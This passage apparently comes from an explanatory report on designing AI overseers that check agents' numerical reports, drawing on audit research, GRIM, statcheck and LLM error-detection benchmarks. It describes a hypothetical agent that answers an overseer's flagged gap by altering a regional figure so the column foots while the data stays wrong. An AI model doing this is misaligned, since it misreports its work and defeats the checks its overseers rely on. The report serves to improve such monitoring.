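A plausible explanation can also hide an error when all the figures are consistent. Suppose the agent had counted a $90,000 order for 3,000 units from the North that the company had not yet delivered. The North's sales would then be $502,000 instead of $412,000, and the three regions would add up to $987,000. Units sold would be 32,900, so the average price would be $30, the same as last year. Revenue would again appear to have grown by 9.7%, but no calculation from the figures on the page would reveal a problem, so the overseer would need the delivery records.

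Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built *AuditFraudBench* from real cases of this broader kind. They began with releases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes its actions over accounting misconduct. A DeepSeek model helped to select the relevant cases and extract the company, the period and the method of manipulation. The researchers then matched each case with the company's original filings and, where they could find one, a corrected filing. The collection covers 84 companies and has three tasks:

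- *Profit source*: the model sees the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation, and judges whether the explanation is right.
- *Misleading narrative*: the model sees only a passage from the original filing and judges whether it is misleading.
- *Fraud pattern*: the model reads a description of the misconduct and assigns it to one of five categories, such as revenue timing or the deferral of expenses.

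The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model | Profit source (34 items) | Misleading narrative (294 items) | Fraud pattern (295 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 6.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1% | 5.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 6.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning | 97.1% | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 100% | 5.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 8B, reasoning | 97.1% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
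| Qwen 8B | 100% | 4.1% | 50.5% |

The near-perfect scores mean little, because all 34 explanations in the profit task are wrong and a program that always answered "wrong" would score 100%. The task is also easy. The model must judge whether management's account explains the change from the original figures to the corrected ones, but managers wrote that account before the correction existed. MQ Associates, for example, reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002, which was later corrected to a loss of $3.7 million. Management's explanation concerned the number of its centres between 1997 and 2000. GPT-5.5 rejected it because the years didn't match, and never identified the real cause. The company had set aside too little for bills it would not collect in full.

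The very low scores in the narrative task are just as hard to interpret. All 294 passages are misleading, so the accuracies are recall rates and no false positive rate can be calculated. The passages also often contain no evidence that they are misleading. The Tribune Company's filing attributed a 2% rise in revenue to publishing, broadcasting and other businesses, while two of its newspapers were inflating their circulation figures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the passage not misleading. A careful human who saw only that passage would probably have agreed, since an honest company could have written the same words.

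Liu and colleagues conclude that the models check for false claims but not for omissions. That seems accurate, but it is less fair as a criticism, because an overseer that treated every ordinary paragraph as possibly incomplete would flag nearly every filing.

The passage most relevant to wrong totals came from Premier Financial Bancorp and gave the bank's total assets as about $62 million, its loans as $332 million and its deposits as $455 million. Loans are part of a bank's assets, so the figures can't all be true. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected this and labeled the passage misleading, even though the prompt didn't include an instruction to check figures. The actual fraud was different. Managers had concealed losses on loans and recorded fictitious ones. Liu and colleagues treat the answers as right for a superficial reason, since the models might have approved the passage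 if its figures had been consistent.

For an overseer of version A, however, this is the skill that matters. The two models found the arithmetic inconsistency even though reassuring text about accounting standards surrounded the figures. They missed the fraud in the same passage, which shows how separate the two problems are. This is only one example, and a gap between 62 and 332 is much easier to see than one between 897 and 987.

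GPT-5.5's verdict on a passage from MQ Associates is a closer example of a plausible story protecting a figure. In the passage, the company admitted that its number of centres had grown by 7.6% a year, while the market had grown by 12.3%. GPT-5.5 treated this as a balanced disclosure and judged the passage not misleading. The admission isn't evidence about the accounts, though a company that concedes a small weakness may well be honest in general.

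### Auditors who see the balance first

For more than forty years, accounting researchers have studied how human auditors deal with the same temptation. An auditor often tests a balance by estimating what it should be and investigating if the client's unaudited figure is very different. The estimate is meant to be independent of that figure, but auditors usually know it already. Kinney and Uecker found in 1982 that the figure drew audit seniors' judgments towards it. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number people have seen influences their later estimates.

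In *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?*, Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) gave 59 senior auditors at a Big Four firm a case from a real audit. The auditors had an average of four years' experience. The client reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, 15% more than the year before. This was overstated by $1 million because the client hadn't updated its standard costs to match actual ones.

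The 59 auditors each received three years of earlier accounts and estimated this year's gross profit. Of these, 31 saw the unaudited balance before making the estimate and 28 did not. They all then saw the current figures and read in the instructions that the audit manager considered the change significant and wanted it investigated. They rated five possible causes, two innocent and three errors, read the result of an audit procedure for each, and finally chose the most likely cause.

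| | Saw the balance first | Estimated without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Ranked the most useful evidence first | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the correct cause | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Chose an innocent cause | 65% | 15% |

The manager's request told both groups about the unusual change, so the difference between them can't be due to one group failing to notice it. Auditors who had seen the balance first seem to have explained the change away. They rated the innocent causes as more likely and gave more weight to the evidence for them. Even among the six who ranked the most useful evidence first, only two chose the correct cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. These subgroups are small, but the difference is very large.

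The auditors who hadn't seen the balance were, on average, slightly less accurate than those who had. Without the error, gross profit would have been about $19.0 million. Auditors who hadn't seen the balance estimated $18.1 million on average, which was $0.9 million too low, while the others estimated $19.7 million, which was $0.7 million too high. The lower estimates were still more useful because the reported balance hadn't influenced them. An estimate of $18.1 million leaves a gap of almost $2 million for the auditor to explain, while an estimate of $19.7 million makes the reported balance seem nearly normal.

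Pike and colleagues acknowledge that audit firms can't simply forbid their staff to see current figures before forming an expectation. They also cite earlier research in which instructions, accountability and experience failed to remove the bias. AI overseers have an advantage here, because a program can delete the 987 from version A, ask the overseer for the total of the regions and then restore the stated figure. Experiments on people don't show whether language models anchor in the same way, but this precaution requires only one extra call to the model.

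### Explanations that auditors write or accept

Auditors can also talk themselves into an explanation. In two experiments reported in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review* (Koonce, 1990), auditors considered a harmless cause for an unusual change in a client's gross margin. They believed in that cause more after writing an explanation of how it could have produced the change, and less after writing a counterexplanation arguing that it was not responsible.

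Koonce expected the task that auditors did first to influence them more, but the data suggested that the later task did. Auditors who argued against the harmless cause and then for it might therefore be more likely to accept it than those who argued against it last. Carletti and colleagues' models also tended to follow whatever came last, although their task otherwise had little in common with the auditors' work.

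Prompts such as "explain any discrepancies" are common but may be risky, because they require an overseer to write the kind of text that made Koonce's auditors more confident in a harmless cause. If models respond as the auditors did, asking the overseer to finish with the best case that the figure is wrong might counteract this.

According to *Comment on 'The Effects of Interference and Availability'* (1997), Anderson and colleagues found that auditors who concentrated on a list of mostly errors tended to give higher probabilities that something was wrong. A list can therefore shift a judgment in either direction, and an overseer with a checklist full of errors might become too suspicious of correct reports.

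A second reader doesn't always solve the problem. In *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, Ballou (1996) studied whether experienced reviewers checking a colleague's work would accept a client's innocent explanation when the accounts contained a misstatement. A memory aid with general guidance on evaluating such work made this less likely, but an instruction to write review notes made it more likely. When reviewers had both, the effects offset each other.

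Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention that the reviewers needed for thinking of other causes. A language model doesn't tire as a person does, but a prompt that asks for a complete written review and a check of every figure also combines two jobs. Putting the check in a separate prompt would easily show whether combining them does any harm.

Auditors may also overrate a check because they like its result. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* reports experiments in which auditors considered a weak procedure stronger when its outcome agreed with the client's unaudited figure. An overseer could make the same mistake with Version A, because its growth claim agrees with the stated total. The agent calculated the growth claim from that total, so the two would agree even if the total were wrong.

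Bell and Wright (1997) report in *When Judgment Counts* that many auditors who chose a wrong explanation could easily have disproved it by checking whether it accounted for the discrepancies they had found. They advise auditors to compare an explanation's effect with both the size and the pattern of the discrepancies, and to think of possible causes themselves before asking management for an explanation.

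Suppose an overseer attributes the $90,000 gap in version A to rounding. Rounding could change each regional figure and the total by at most $500, which explains a gap of at most $2,000. The explanation sounds reasonable, but the actual gap is 45 times that size.

### When context is a good reason

There is a strong case for an overseer to trust plausible explanations, because most odd figures have innocent causes. *AS 2305*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists unusual transactions, accounting changes, business changes and random fluctuation, as well as misstatements, among the reasons a normally stable relationship might change. An overseer that ignored all context would flag every company whose figures shifted because it had opened a factory or sold a division.

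Every auditor in the experiment by Pike and colleagues worked on a case with a real error, so the experiment can't rule out that blind estimates also lead to more false alarms. The auditors who hadn't seen the balance may have been more suspicious in general, and they might have objected more often to a correct balance too.

But suspicion alone doesn't seem to explain their success. About 24 of the 28 blamed an error, and 15 of those picked the right one out of three, compared with about eight expected from guessing. In the other group, only about 11 of the 31 blamed an error, and four of those picked the right one, roughly as many as expected from guessing.

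An explanation should reassure an overseer only if it accompanies correct figures more often than wrong ones. Suppose one odd figure in ten is an error, and 60% of reports with a correct odd figure mention a new distributor. If only 20% of reports with a wrong figure mention one, the mention lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 4%. If 60% of reports with a wrong figure mention one, the chance stays at 10%, however convincing the explanation sounds.

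A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any figure, so the explanations in agents' reports may often be written to fit the figures. An explanation deserves more weight when it is supported by evidence independent of the figure, such as a signed contract with a distributor.

Whether an explanation can account for a discrepancy also depends on how the figures are related. A new distributor can explain why sales differ from last year's, because nothing requires the two years to match. But it can't explain a total of 987 when the three regions' sales add up to 897, because the distributor's orders would already be in one of the regional figures.

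## Recalculating totals and testing whether reported statistics are possible

An overseer can add up the three regions without forming a view on the distributor. Auditors treat this kind of check as a separate procedure called recalculation. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, defines it as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information". ACCA, an international accountancy body, lists it separately from analytical procedures, which rest on an expectation that may be wrong.

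Auditors have names for the common forms:

- *Footing* is adding up a column of figures to see whether it gives the stated total.
- *Cross-footing* is adding up a table in both directions. The row totals and the column totals must give the same grand total.
- *Tie-out* is checking that a figure agrees with the same or a linked figure in another place or another statement.

Cross-footing can show where an error is. Suppose a table splits the regional sales by half-year, and someone has typed 130 instead of 103 for the West's second half.

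| Sales (thousand dollars) | January–June | July–December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 212 | 412 |
| South | 140 | 147 | 287 |
| West | 95 | 130 | 198 |
| All regions | 435 | 462 | 897 |

The West row and the July–December column each add up to 27 more than their stated totals, and they intersect at the wrong entry. The size of the gap also hints that two neighbouring digits were swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Both this gap of 27 and version A's gap of 90 are multiples of nine, but one gap in nine would be by chance, so this is weak evidence.

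Cross-footing also catches some errors that cancel out. If the North's first-half figure were 10 too high and the South's 10 too low, the column would still add up, but the two rows would not. ACCA warns that analytical procedures have the same problem, because comparing only large aggregates can hide differences that offset each other.

### The procedure and its tolerance

An overseer can carry out all of these checks in four steps:

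1. Extract the figures, with their labels, units and periods.
2. Write down the relations that must hold among them.
3. Compute each relation.
4. Compare the result with the stated figure, allowing for rounding.

The second step takes the most understanding. The three regions' revenues have to add up to the total only because the company has no other revenue. That knowledge has to come from a fixed list of rules, as in Panda's checker for financial statements, or from a model's reading of the document.

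The fourth step needs a tolerance, because authors round their figures and a correct column may then not add up exactly. Rounding to the nearest unit moves a figure by at most half a unit. In a column with *n* parts, it can move the sum of the parts by up to *n*/2 units and the total by another half unit in the opposite direction. The printed parts and the printed total can therefore disagree by up to

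(*n* + 1) / 2 units

without anyone having made a mistake. For version A's three regions this is 2 units, the same $2,000 limit that earlier ruled out rounding as an explanation.

This worst case occurs with parts of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which add up to 10.5. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it would print the parts as 2, 4 and 6 and the total as 10, although the printed parts add up to 12.

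For long columns, the worst-case formula allows too large a gap, because rounding errors mostly cancel. With 99 parts, it allows 50 units. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −½ and +½, each has a variance of 1/12, and the gap has a standard deviation of √((*n* + 1)/12), or about 2.9 units for 99 parts. A gap of 20 units would pass the worst-case formula, though rounding would almost never produce one. An overseer could instead flag any gap above three standard deviations, about 9 units here, and accept a rare false alarm.

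Applied to version A, the checks give these results.

| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Footing this year's total | 412 + 287 + 198 = 897, against a stated 987 | Fails by 90, with a tolerance of 2 |
| Tie-out of the growth claim | 987 / 900 − 1 = 9.7%, against "almost 10%" | Passes |
| Footing last year's total | The report gives no regional figures for last year | Not possible |
| Cross-footing | The regions appear in one column only | Not possible |

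*AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. For an AI overseer, this means that an agent's assurance that it has checked its own totals is weaker evidence than an addition the overseer runs itself. The standard also notes that auditors might test every item instead of a sample when a computer can apply the procedure to all of them, and footing is such a procedure.

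### Means that no set of answers can produce

Scientific papers often have no column of figures to add up, but their statistics must still meet arithmetic constraints. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies to averages of whole numbers, such as ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

Suppose 25 customers rate a product in whole numbers and the report gives a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a mean of 3.47 would require a sum of 3.47 × 25 = 86.75. The nearest possible sums are 86, which gives a mean of 3.44, and 87, which gives 3.48. Neither mean rounds to 3.47, so either the reported mean or the number of customers is wrong.

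The possible means for 25 people are 0.04 apart. Only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur, so the test would catch about three quarters of means that were wrong at random. With 90 people it would catch about a tenth, and with 100 or more it would catch none. If the report averages several questions per person, the test depends on the total number of answers. If 25 customers each answer four questions, there are 100 answers, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

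*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) examined 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 more than one. Brown and Heathers then asked for some of the underlying data. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) recounts that in one case the data showed Brown and Heathers were mistaken, because they had overlooked that the measure averaged several questions. According to Allard, Jordan Anaya soon extended the idea to standard deviations in a test called GRIMMER.

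### Recomputing p-values

A typical psychology paper reports a test statistic, which measures an effect against the noise in the data, and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. It also reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked reported p-values with a program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the exact format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and compares it with the reported one. The program allows for rounding. For example, a paper might report a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below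 .05. Recomputing from exactly 2.0 gives .055, which looks like an error. But 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

The program found 258,105 results in 16,695 articles. About half of the articles (49.6%) contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% contained at least one gross inconsistency, where the reported and recomputed p-values fell on opposite sides of the .05 threshold.

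Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may fail to double-check a significant result because it agrees with what they expected. If so, wrong p-values go unnoticed when they fit a plausible story, much as a wrong revenue total does. They also consider deliberate rounding down and journals' preference for significant results, but their data can't distinguish among these explanations.

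The German Psychological Society (2016) objected after someone used the program to screen about 50,000 papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a public comment site, without first giving authors a chance to respond. Authors also found it difficult to remove an entry after an error turned out to be a false alarm. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argued that the program can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards, and an adjusted value no longer matches its test statistic.

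The developers thought one of the society's main worries was that nobody knew the program's error rates. They measured those rates in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), using 1,120 results that other researchers had checked by hand. The table covers the 685 results that statcheck could read. The strict standard counts two disputed practices as real errors: reporting a p-value as exactly .000, and giving uncorrected degrees of freedom beside a corrected p-value.

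| Setting | Correct flags | False flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, lenient standard | 34 | 26 | 0 |
| Default, strict standard | 52 | 8 | 0 |
| Detects one-sided tests, lenient standard | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Detects one-sided tests, strict standard | 47 | 1 | 5 |

Both sides could find support in these results. In the first row, statcheck correctly passed 96% of the consistent results, but 26 of its 60 flags were false because errors were rare. Under the strict standard, only 8 flags were false, so much of the disagreement was about what counts as an error.

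The developers examined Schmidt's objection and found that corrections were more common than they had first estimated. But in a separate set of articles that used corrections, only 97 of 798 inconsistencies were associated with one, so corrections don't explain most of what statcheck finds. The share was higher, at a third, for Greenhouse–Geisser, a common correction.

The last row of the table originally gave 5 false flags. Pleunes noticed that this didn't fit the reported percentages, and the developers corrected it to 1. Adding up the row would have exposed the error too. The row also includes 632 results that statcheck rightly passed, so the original counts sum to 47 + 5 + 632 + 5 = 689, four more than the 685 results in the test.

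A more lasting weakness is that statcheck misses many results. It detected only 61.2% of the hand-checked results, and it generally can't read tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings of text and found that using a semicolon instead of a comma, or square brackets instead of round ones, was enough to make it miss a result. When Böschen labelled made-up results with each letter of the alphabet, in capitals and lower case, statcheck detected 46 and misidentified the type of test in 43 of them.

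Böschen also cites a calculation by Schmidt that puts statcheck's sensitivity (recall) at 52%, far below the developers' 85% to 100%. The two estimates are probably compatible. If statcheck reads 61.2% of results and catches 85.3% of the errors among them, it catches about 52% of all errors, assuming that unread results contain errors at the same rate. An overseer that reports "no inconsistencies found" should therefore also report how many figures it checked.

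Even a complete check would not show which number is wrong. According to the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, it detects only whether a set of numbers is consistent, so when the numbers conflict, the error may be in the test statistic rather than the p-value. Böschen also notes that a p-value passes as consistent even when researchers should have corrected it for multiple tests and didn't.

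### A language model as error finder

GRIM and statcheck each test one relation. A language model can look for any relation a paper ought to satisfy, but is less predictable. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty proofs and tables that disagree with the text. A second GPT-5 call then removes the items it classifies as false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 published AI papers for less than $0.50 each, and it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

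The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, was 83.2%. They drew the 60 from papers with at least one flag that the checker labeled potentially substantive, so precision may differ for other papers. The study doesn't give a false positive rate for correct papers, because the checker flagged something in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers and none of them is known to be free of mistakes.

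Many of the false alarms came from misread text. In one paper, the software that converts pages to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. In another, it misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition.

For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them:

- 66.7% of mistakes in formulas;
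- 61.9% in tables and figures;
- 55.9% in text;
- 53.8% in cross-references.

We would expect the opposite order if models were better with prose than with numbers. But the differences are small for a sample of 90 mistakes split into four groups, and the group for tables and figures mixes wrong calculations with bad captions and mismatches. One confirmed mistake in that group was a tie-out failure in a robotics paper, where the text gave 500 optimization steps and a table gave 1,000.

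The study's abstract gives a correctly calculated percentage but misdescribes it. It states that the checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. In the body of the paper, the checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right. Dividing 157 by 207 gives 75.8%, so repeating the division reveals no error. But the abstract describes a share of all the mistakes, which is 157 / 240, or 65.4%. To notice this, an overseer has to choose the right denominator, which is the second step of the procedure.

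### Calculating in prose or in code

A model can do the third step, the computing, in two ways. It can write out the calculation in words and numbers, which researchers call chain of thought, or write a short program and let a computer run it, which they call program of thought.

Doing calculations in code removes most arithmetic errors. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 worked out how to solve financial problems, and a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned the reasoning into a Python program while ignoring the first model's numbers. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors and brought accuracy to 87.82%.

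The overall benefit of using code can be much smaller. In *FinMMR* (2025), where the financial problems include images, models averaged 37.64% with code and 36.20% without. This smaller benefit is compatible with the larger one if most failures on the image problems came from misreading the figures or choosing the wrong formula, before any arithmetic.

How much code can help depends on the share of errors that are calculation errors, and estimates of that share vary widely. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) puts it at 38.8% for its base system, while Guan and colleagues put it at about 1%. Even at the higher figure, a perfect calculator would leave about three fifths of the errors uncorrected.

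Newer models still sometimes make mistakes. In *QuantEval* (2026), GPT-5 scored below 60% on quantitative reasoning, and models often found a relevant formula but then made mistakes in arithmetic or units. These problems are much harder than adding three regional sales figures, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. In *QuantEval*'s programming tasks, commercial models often wrote code that ran but gave different results from those of human experts.

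Some systems let the model repair its own program. In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026), a model first converts phrases such as "10 billion" into plain numbers and describes how the figures are related. A second stage writes the code, and if the program crashes or its result fails a check, the model tries again. Retrying helps with errors such as division by zero. But if the model misreads the West's 198 as 189, the program will add the three numbers correctly and return 888, with no crash to reveal the mistake.

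Pleunes's thesis best illustrates how much these checks depend on extraction, because it uses an OpenAI model to extract the figures and Python to do the calculation for both statcheck and GRIM.

This worked very well for statcheck. After Pleunes set aside entries that should not have been in the reference list, the script found 805 of 818 results (98.4%), including many in formats the original program can't read. Under the strict standard it raised four false alarms, three of which occurred because the model misread the sign before the p-value, for example taking "<" for ">". Running every article three times and keeping the most frequent answer cost about two cents per article.

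The script worked badly for GRIM, even with a larger model. In 30 articles with means that GRIM can test, it flagged 104 means as impossible, but only 20 of these matched errors that Brown and Heathers had marked. Their markings are incomplete, so a few of the other 84 may be real errors. Most of the false alarms came from means of data that weren't whole numbers, which GRIM can't test. The script also missed 41 of the 61 marked errors. More than half of these were in tables it couldn't extract, and in seven cases it matched the mean with the wrong sample size.

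The difference probably comes from where the numbers appear in an article. A test statistic is usually next to its p-value, but a mean may be pages away from its sample size, and the script read each article in pieces of 1,000 words. The mathematics can't explain the difference, because the formula for GRIM is simpler than the one for a p-value. The models were GPT-4o and its smaller version, and a current model that reads the whole article at once would probably do much better. Still, Qwen2.5-VL may have had the same difficulty connecting distant passages in Alharbi's experiment.

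The main reason for an overseer of sales reports to use code is probably that a program adds up every column it receives, while a model that can add may still skip a sum because the text sounds right. The program can also catch some extraction errors by searching the report for each number the model extracted. If 189 appears nowhere in version A, the model has misread something. This search doesn't catch a number that is in the report but belongs to another line or year, so the overseer should keep each figure's label and location with its value.

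### A column that adds up to the wrong total

Footing reveals a gap of 90 in version A but doesn't show which figure is wrong. Suppose the overseer sends the report back to the agent, saying that the regions don't add up to 987. The agent could look up the sales records and correct the total to 897. It could also make the figures add up by keeping the total and raising the West's sales by 90, which would produce version B.

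| Item | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, North (thousand dollars) | 412 | 412 |
| Sales, South (thousand dollars) | 287 | 287 |
| Sales, West (thousand dollars) | 198 | 288 |
| Sum of the regions | 897 | 987 |
| Total revenue, as stated | 987 | 987 |

The West's actual sales were still only $198,000, so version B contains two wrong figures where version A had one. Yet it passes footing exactly, and its growth claim still agrees with its total. Writing the calculation as code or tightening the tolerance wouldn't help. The overseer needs to compare the figures with something outside the sales column, such as the number of units sold (a ratio test) or the West's sales records.

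## Telling an error from a line that is not shown

Version B passes footing although two of its figures are wrong. An overseer can just as easily make the opposite mistake. It can add a column properly, find that the sum doesn't match the total, and flag an error when the figures are all correct and the report has left out one of the lines.

Footing proves that version A contains an error only because the company sells in three regions and has no other revenue. Without that fact, the company might also have a web shop with sales of $90,000 that the agent didn't list. The stated total of 987 could then be correct.

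### When a gap proves an error

Let *T* be the stated total, *S* the sum of the parts on the page and *U* the sum of any parts that the report omits. If all the figures are right, then, apart from rounding,

*T* = *S* + *U*

What an overseer can conclude from a gap depends on what it knows about *U*:

- If the list is complete, *U* is zero, and any gap larger than rounding allows is an error.
- If the list may be incomplete but the missing parts can't be negative, a sum above the total is an error, while a sum below it may be an error or may only reflect the missing parts.
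- If the missing parts can be positive or negative, as with other income and expenses, a gap alone proves nothing.

Applied to the sales report (and ignoring refunds), this gives four different cases.

| What the report contains | Sum of the parts | Stated total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions, and a statement that there is no other revenue | 897 | 987 | Inconsistent |
| Three regions only | 897 | 987 | Undetermined, because unlisted sales of 90 would explain the gap |
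| Three regions only | 897 | 879 | Inconsistent, because unlisted sales can't be −18 |
| Three regions and web sales of 90 | 987 | 987 | Consistent |

An overseer that can only answer "error" or "no error" has no correct answer when a gap could come from either an error or a line that is not shown. In that case, an overseer should report the gap and ask the agent what accounts for it.

### A test with abbreviated statements

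Panda's benchmark, FinVerBench, tests how well models make this distinction, though that was not the original aim. It uses the annual filings of 43 large US companies. Panda extracted the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement from the filings' machine-readable tags, an average of 37 current-year figures per company. Real statements have many more lines, so even the correct versions in the benchmark are incomplete.

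A program then inserted one error at a time by raising or lowering a single figure, mostly by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The errors fall into four categories:

- *arithmetic*, where a part or subtotal no longer fits the total above it;
- *cross-statement*, where, for example, net income differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement;
- *year-over-year*, where a figure no longer fits the previous year's;
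- *magnitude*, where the program changed any visible figure by a set amount to test how large an error must be before a checker notices it.

This produced 1,942 faulty sets of statements to go with the 43 clean ones. In 119 of the faulty sets, the altered figure didn't appear in the text given to the model. Panda relabelled these as "not enough information" and excluded them when scoring the models.

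Panda also wrote a conventional program that checks 15 relations, all of which hold exactly in the clean statements. The program raised no false alarms and found 52.8% of the errors in the full set.

| Category | Errors | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-statement | 738 | 100% |
| Magnitude | 172 | 32.0% |
| Arithmetic | 516 | 31.0% |
| Year-over-year | 516 | 14.2% |

Many of the cross-statement errors are numeric mismatches, which a tie-out finds easily. For other errors, detection depended mainly on whether the altered figure belonged to one of the 15 relations. Error size hardly mattered at the strictest setting, but recall fell to 21.5% when the program ignored gaps below 5%.

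Panda then extended the program to 30 relations. It found every error, but it also flagged every clean statement because the longer list treated *U* as zero where it wasn't. One new rule, for example, required capital expenditure to equal cash from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. On clean statements, the two sides of such a rule could differ by more than 1,000%.

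### Fourteen runs on the same statements

Panda compared language models on 105 cases, made up of the 43 clean statements and 62 with errors. Fourteen runs were complete. Panda excluded a fifteenth run, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 40 of its 108 calls failed.

| System | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Program with 15 relations | 51.6% | 0% |
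| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The seven runs in the last row flagged every case, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can tell flawed statements from clean ones. Newer models weren't better. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 passed every clean statement, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed none, though the two runs may have used different reasoning settings.

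A low false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. As *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) points out, it can also come from a reluctance to flag anything. A standard measure, *d′*, separates the two:

*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and a checker that guesses has a *d′* of zero. For Qwen 3 235B, *d′* is 1.52 − 0.66 = 0.86. For Gemma 3 27B, it is 0 + 0.81 = 0.81. The two models were about equally good at telling faulty statements from clean ones, and their rows in the table look very different because Qwen was much readier to flag statements.

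### Correct sums and wrong conclusions

Panda read the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had found a real gap between figures on the page, but the gap had an innocent cause.

For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables (money that customers owe) and inventory and got $18.2 billion, but the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The addition was correct. The total also included $16.8 billion of other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, that the abbreviated statement didn't list. Assets like these can't be negative, so in a correct statement the listed parts can add up to less than the total but not more.

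For Amazon, the model subtracted tax from pre-tax income and compared the result, $60.9 billion, with a net income of $77.7 billion. Panda attributes the difference to income from companies that Amazon partly owns and to other unlisted items. Such items can raise or lower net income, so a gap in either direction would have been inconclusive.

GPT-4.1 passed only two clean statements, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to nearly add up. For Berkshire Hathaway, its answer included the qualification that the figures were consistent at the level of detail given. None of the 41 false alarms included a similar qualification.

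Running the additions as code wouldn't have prevented these false alarms, as Panda also argues. The mistake was in deciding which relations between the figures must hold, and a program would only have confirmed that Cisco's three visible items come to $18.2 billion.

### The checklist in the prompt

The prompt was part of the problem. Panda gave every model a checklist of relations, and one item asked whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets. For a company with prepaid expenses, the correct answer is no. Another item asked whether current assets plus property equal total assets, which leaves out goodwill and long-term investments. A model could answer each question correctly, find that several checks failed, and reasonably conclude that something was wrong.

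Panda therefore warns against reading the results as a general ranking of models. The prompt did include an instruction to report only clear errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed all 43 clean statements with the same checklist, so the checklist alone doesn't force a false alarm. MiniMax M2.5, one of the seven models that flagged everything, also did so with a shorter prompt that had no checklist, though this was only one model.

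Panda published a second prompt with a warning that the visible parts may not make up the whole subtotal, but didn't compare the models on it. This prompt could cause the opposite problem, because it includes an instruction not to mark a gap as an error if omitted items could explain it. Many reports have a column of regions and a total without any statement that the list is complete, and an overseer that followed the instruction strictly would accept a total of 987 in any of them.

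*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of prompt comparison that is missing here, but on a different task. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. The researchers wrote 48 pairs of backtests, identical except that one of each pair contained a flaw in its method, such as using prices from the future. They presented each backtest as both prose and code. The results below are for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the code versions.

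| Prompt | Flaws found | Clean backtests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| The same, with a list of eight kinds of flaw | 100% | 20.8% |
| The same list, with a note that clean backtests are common | 100% | 0% |

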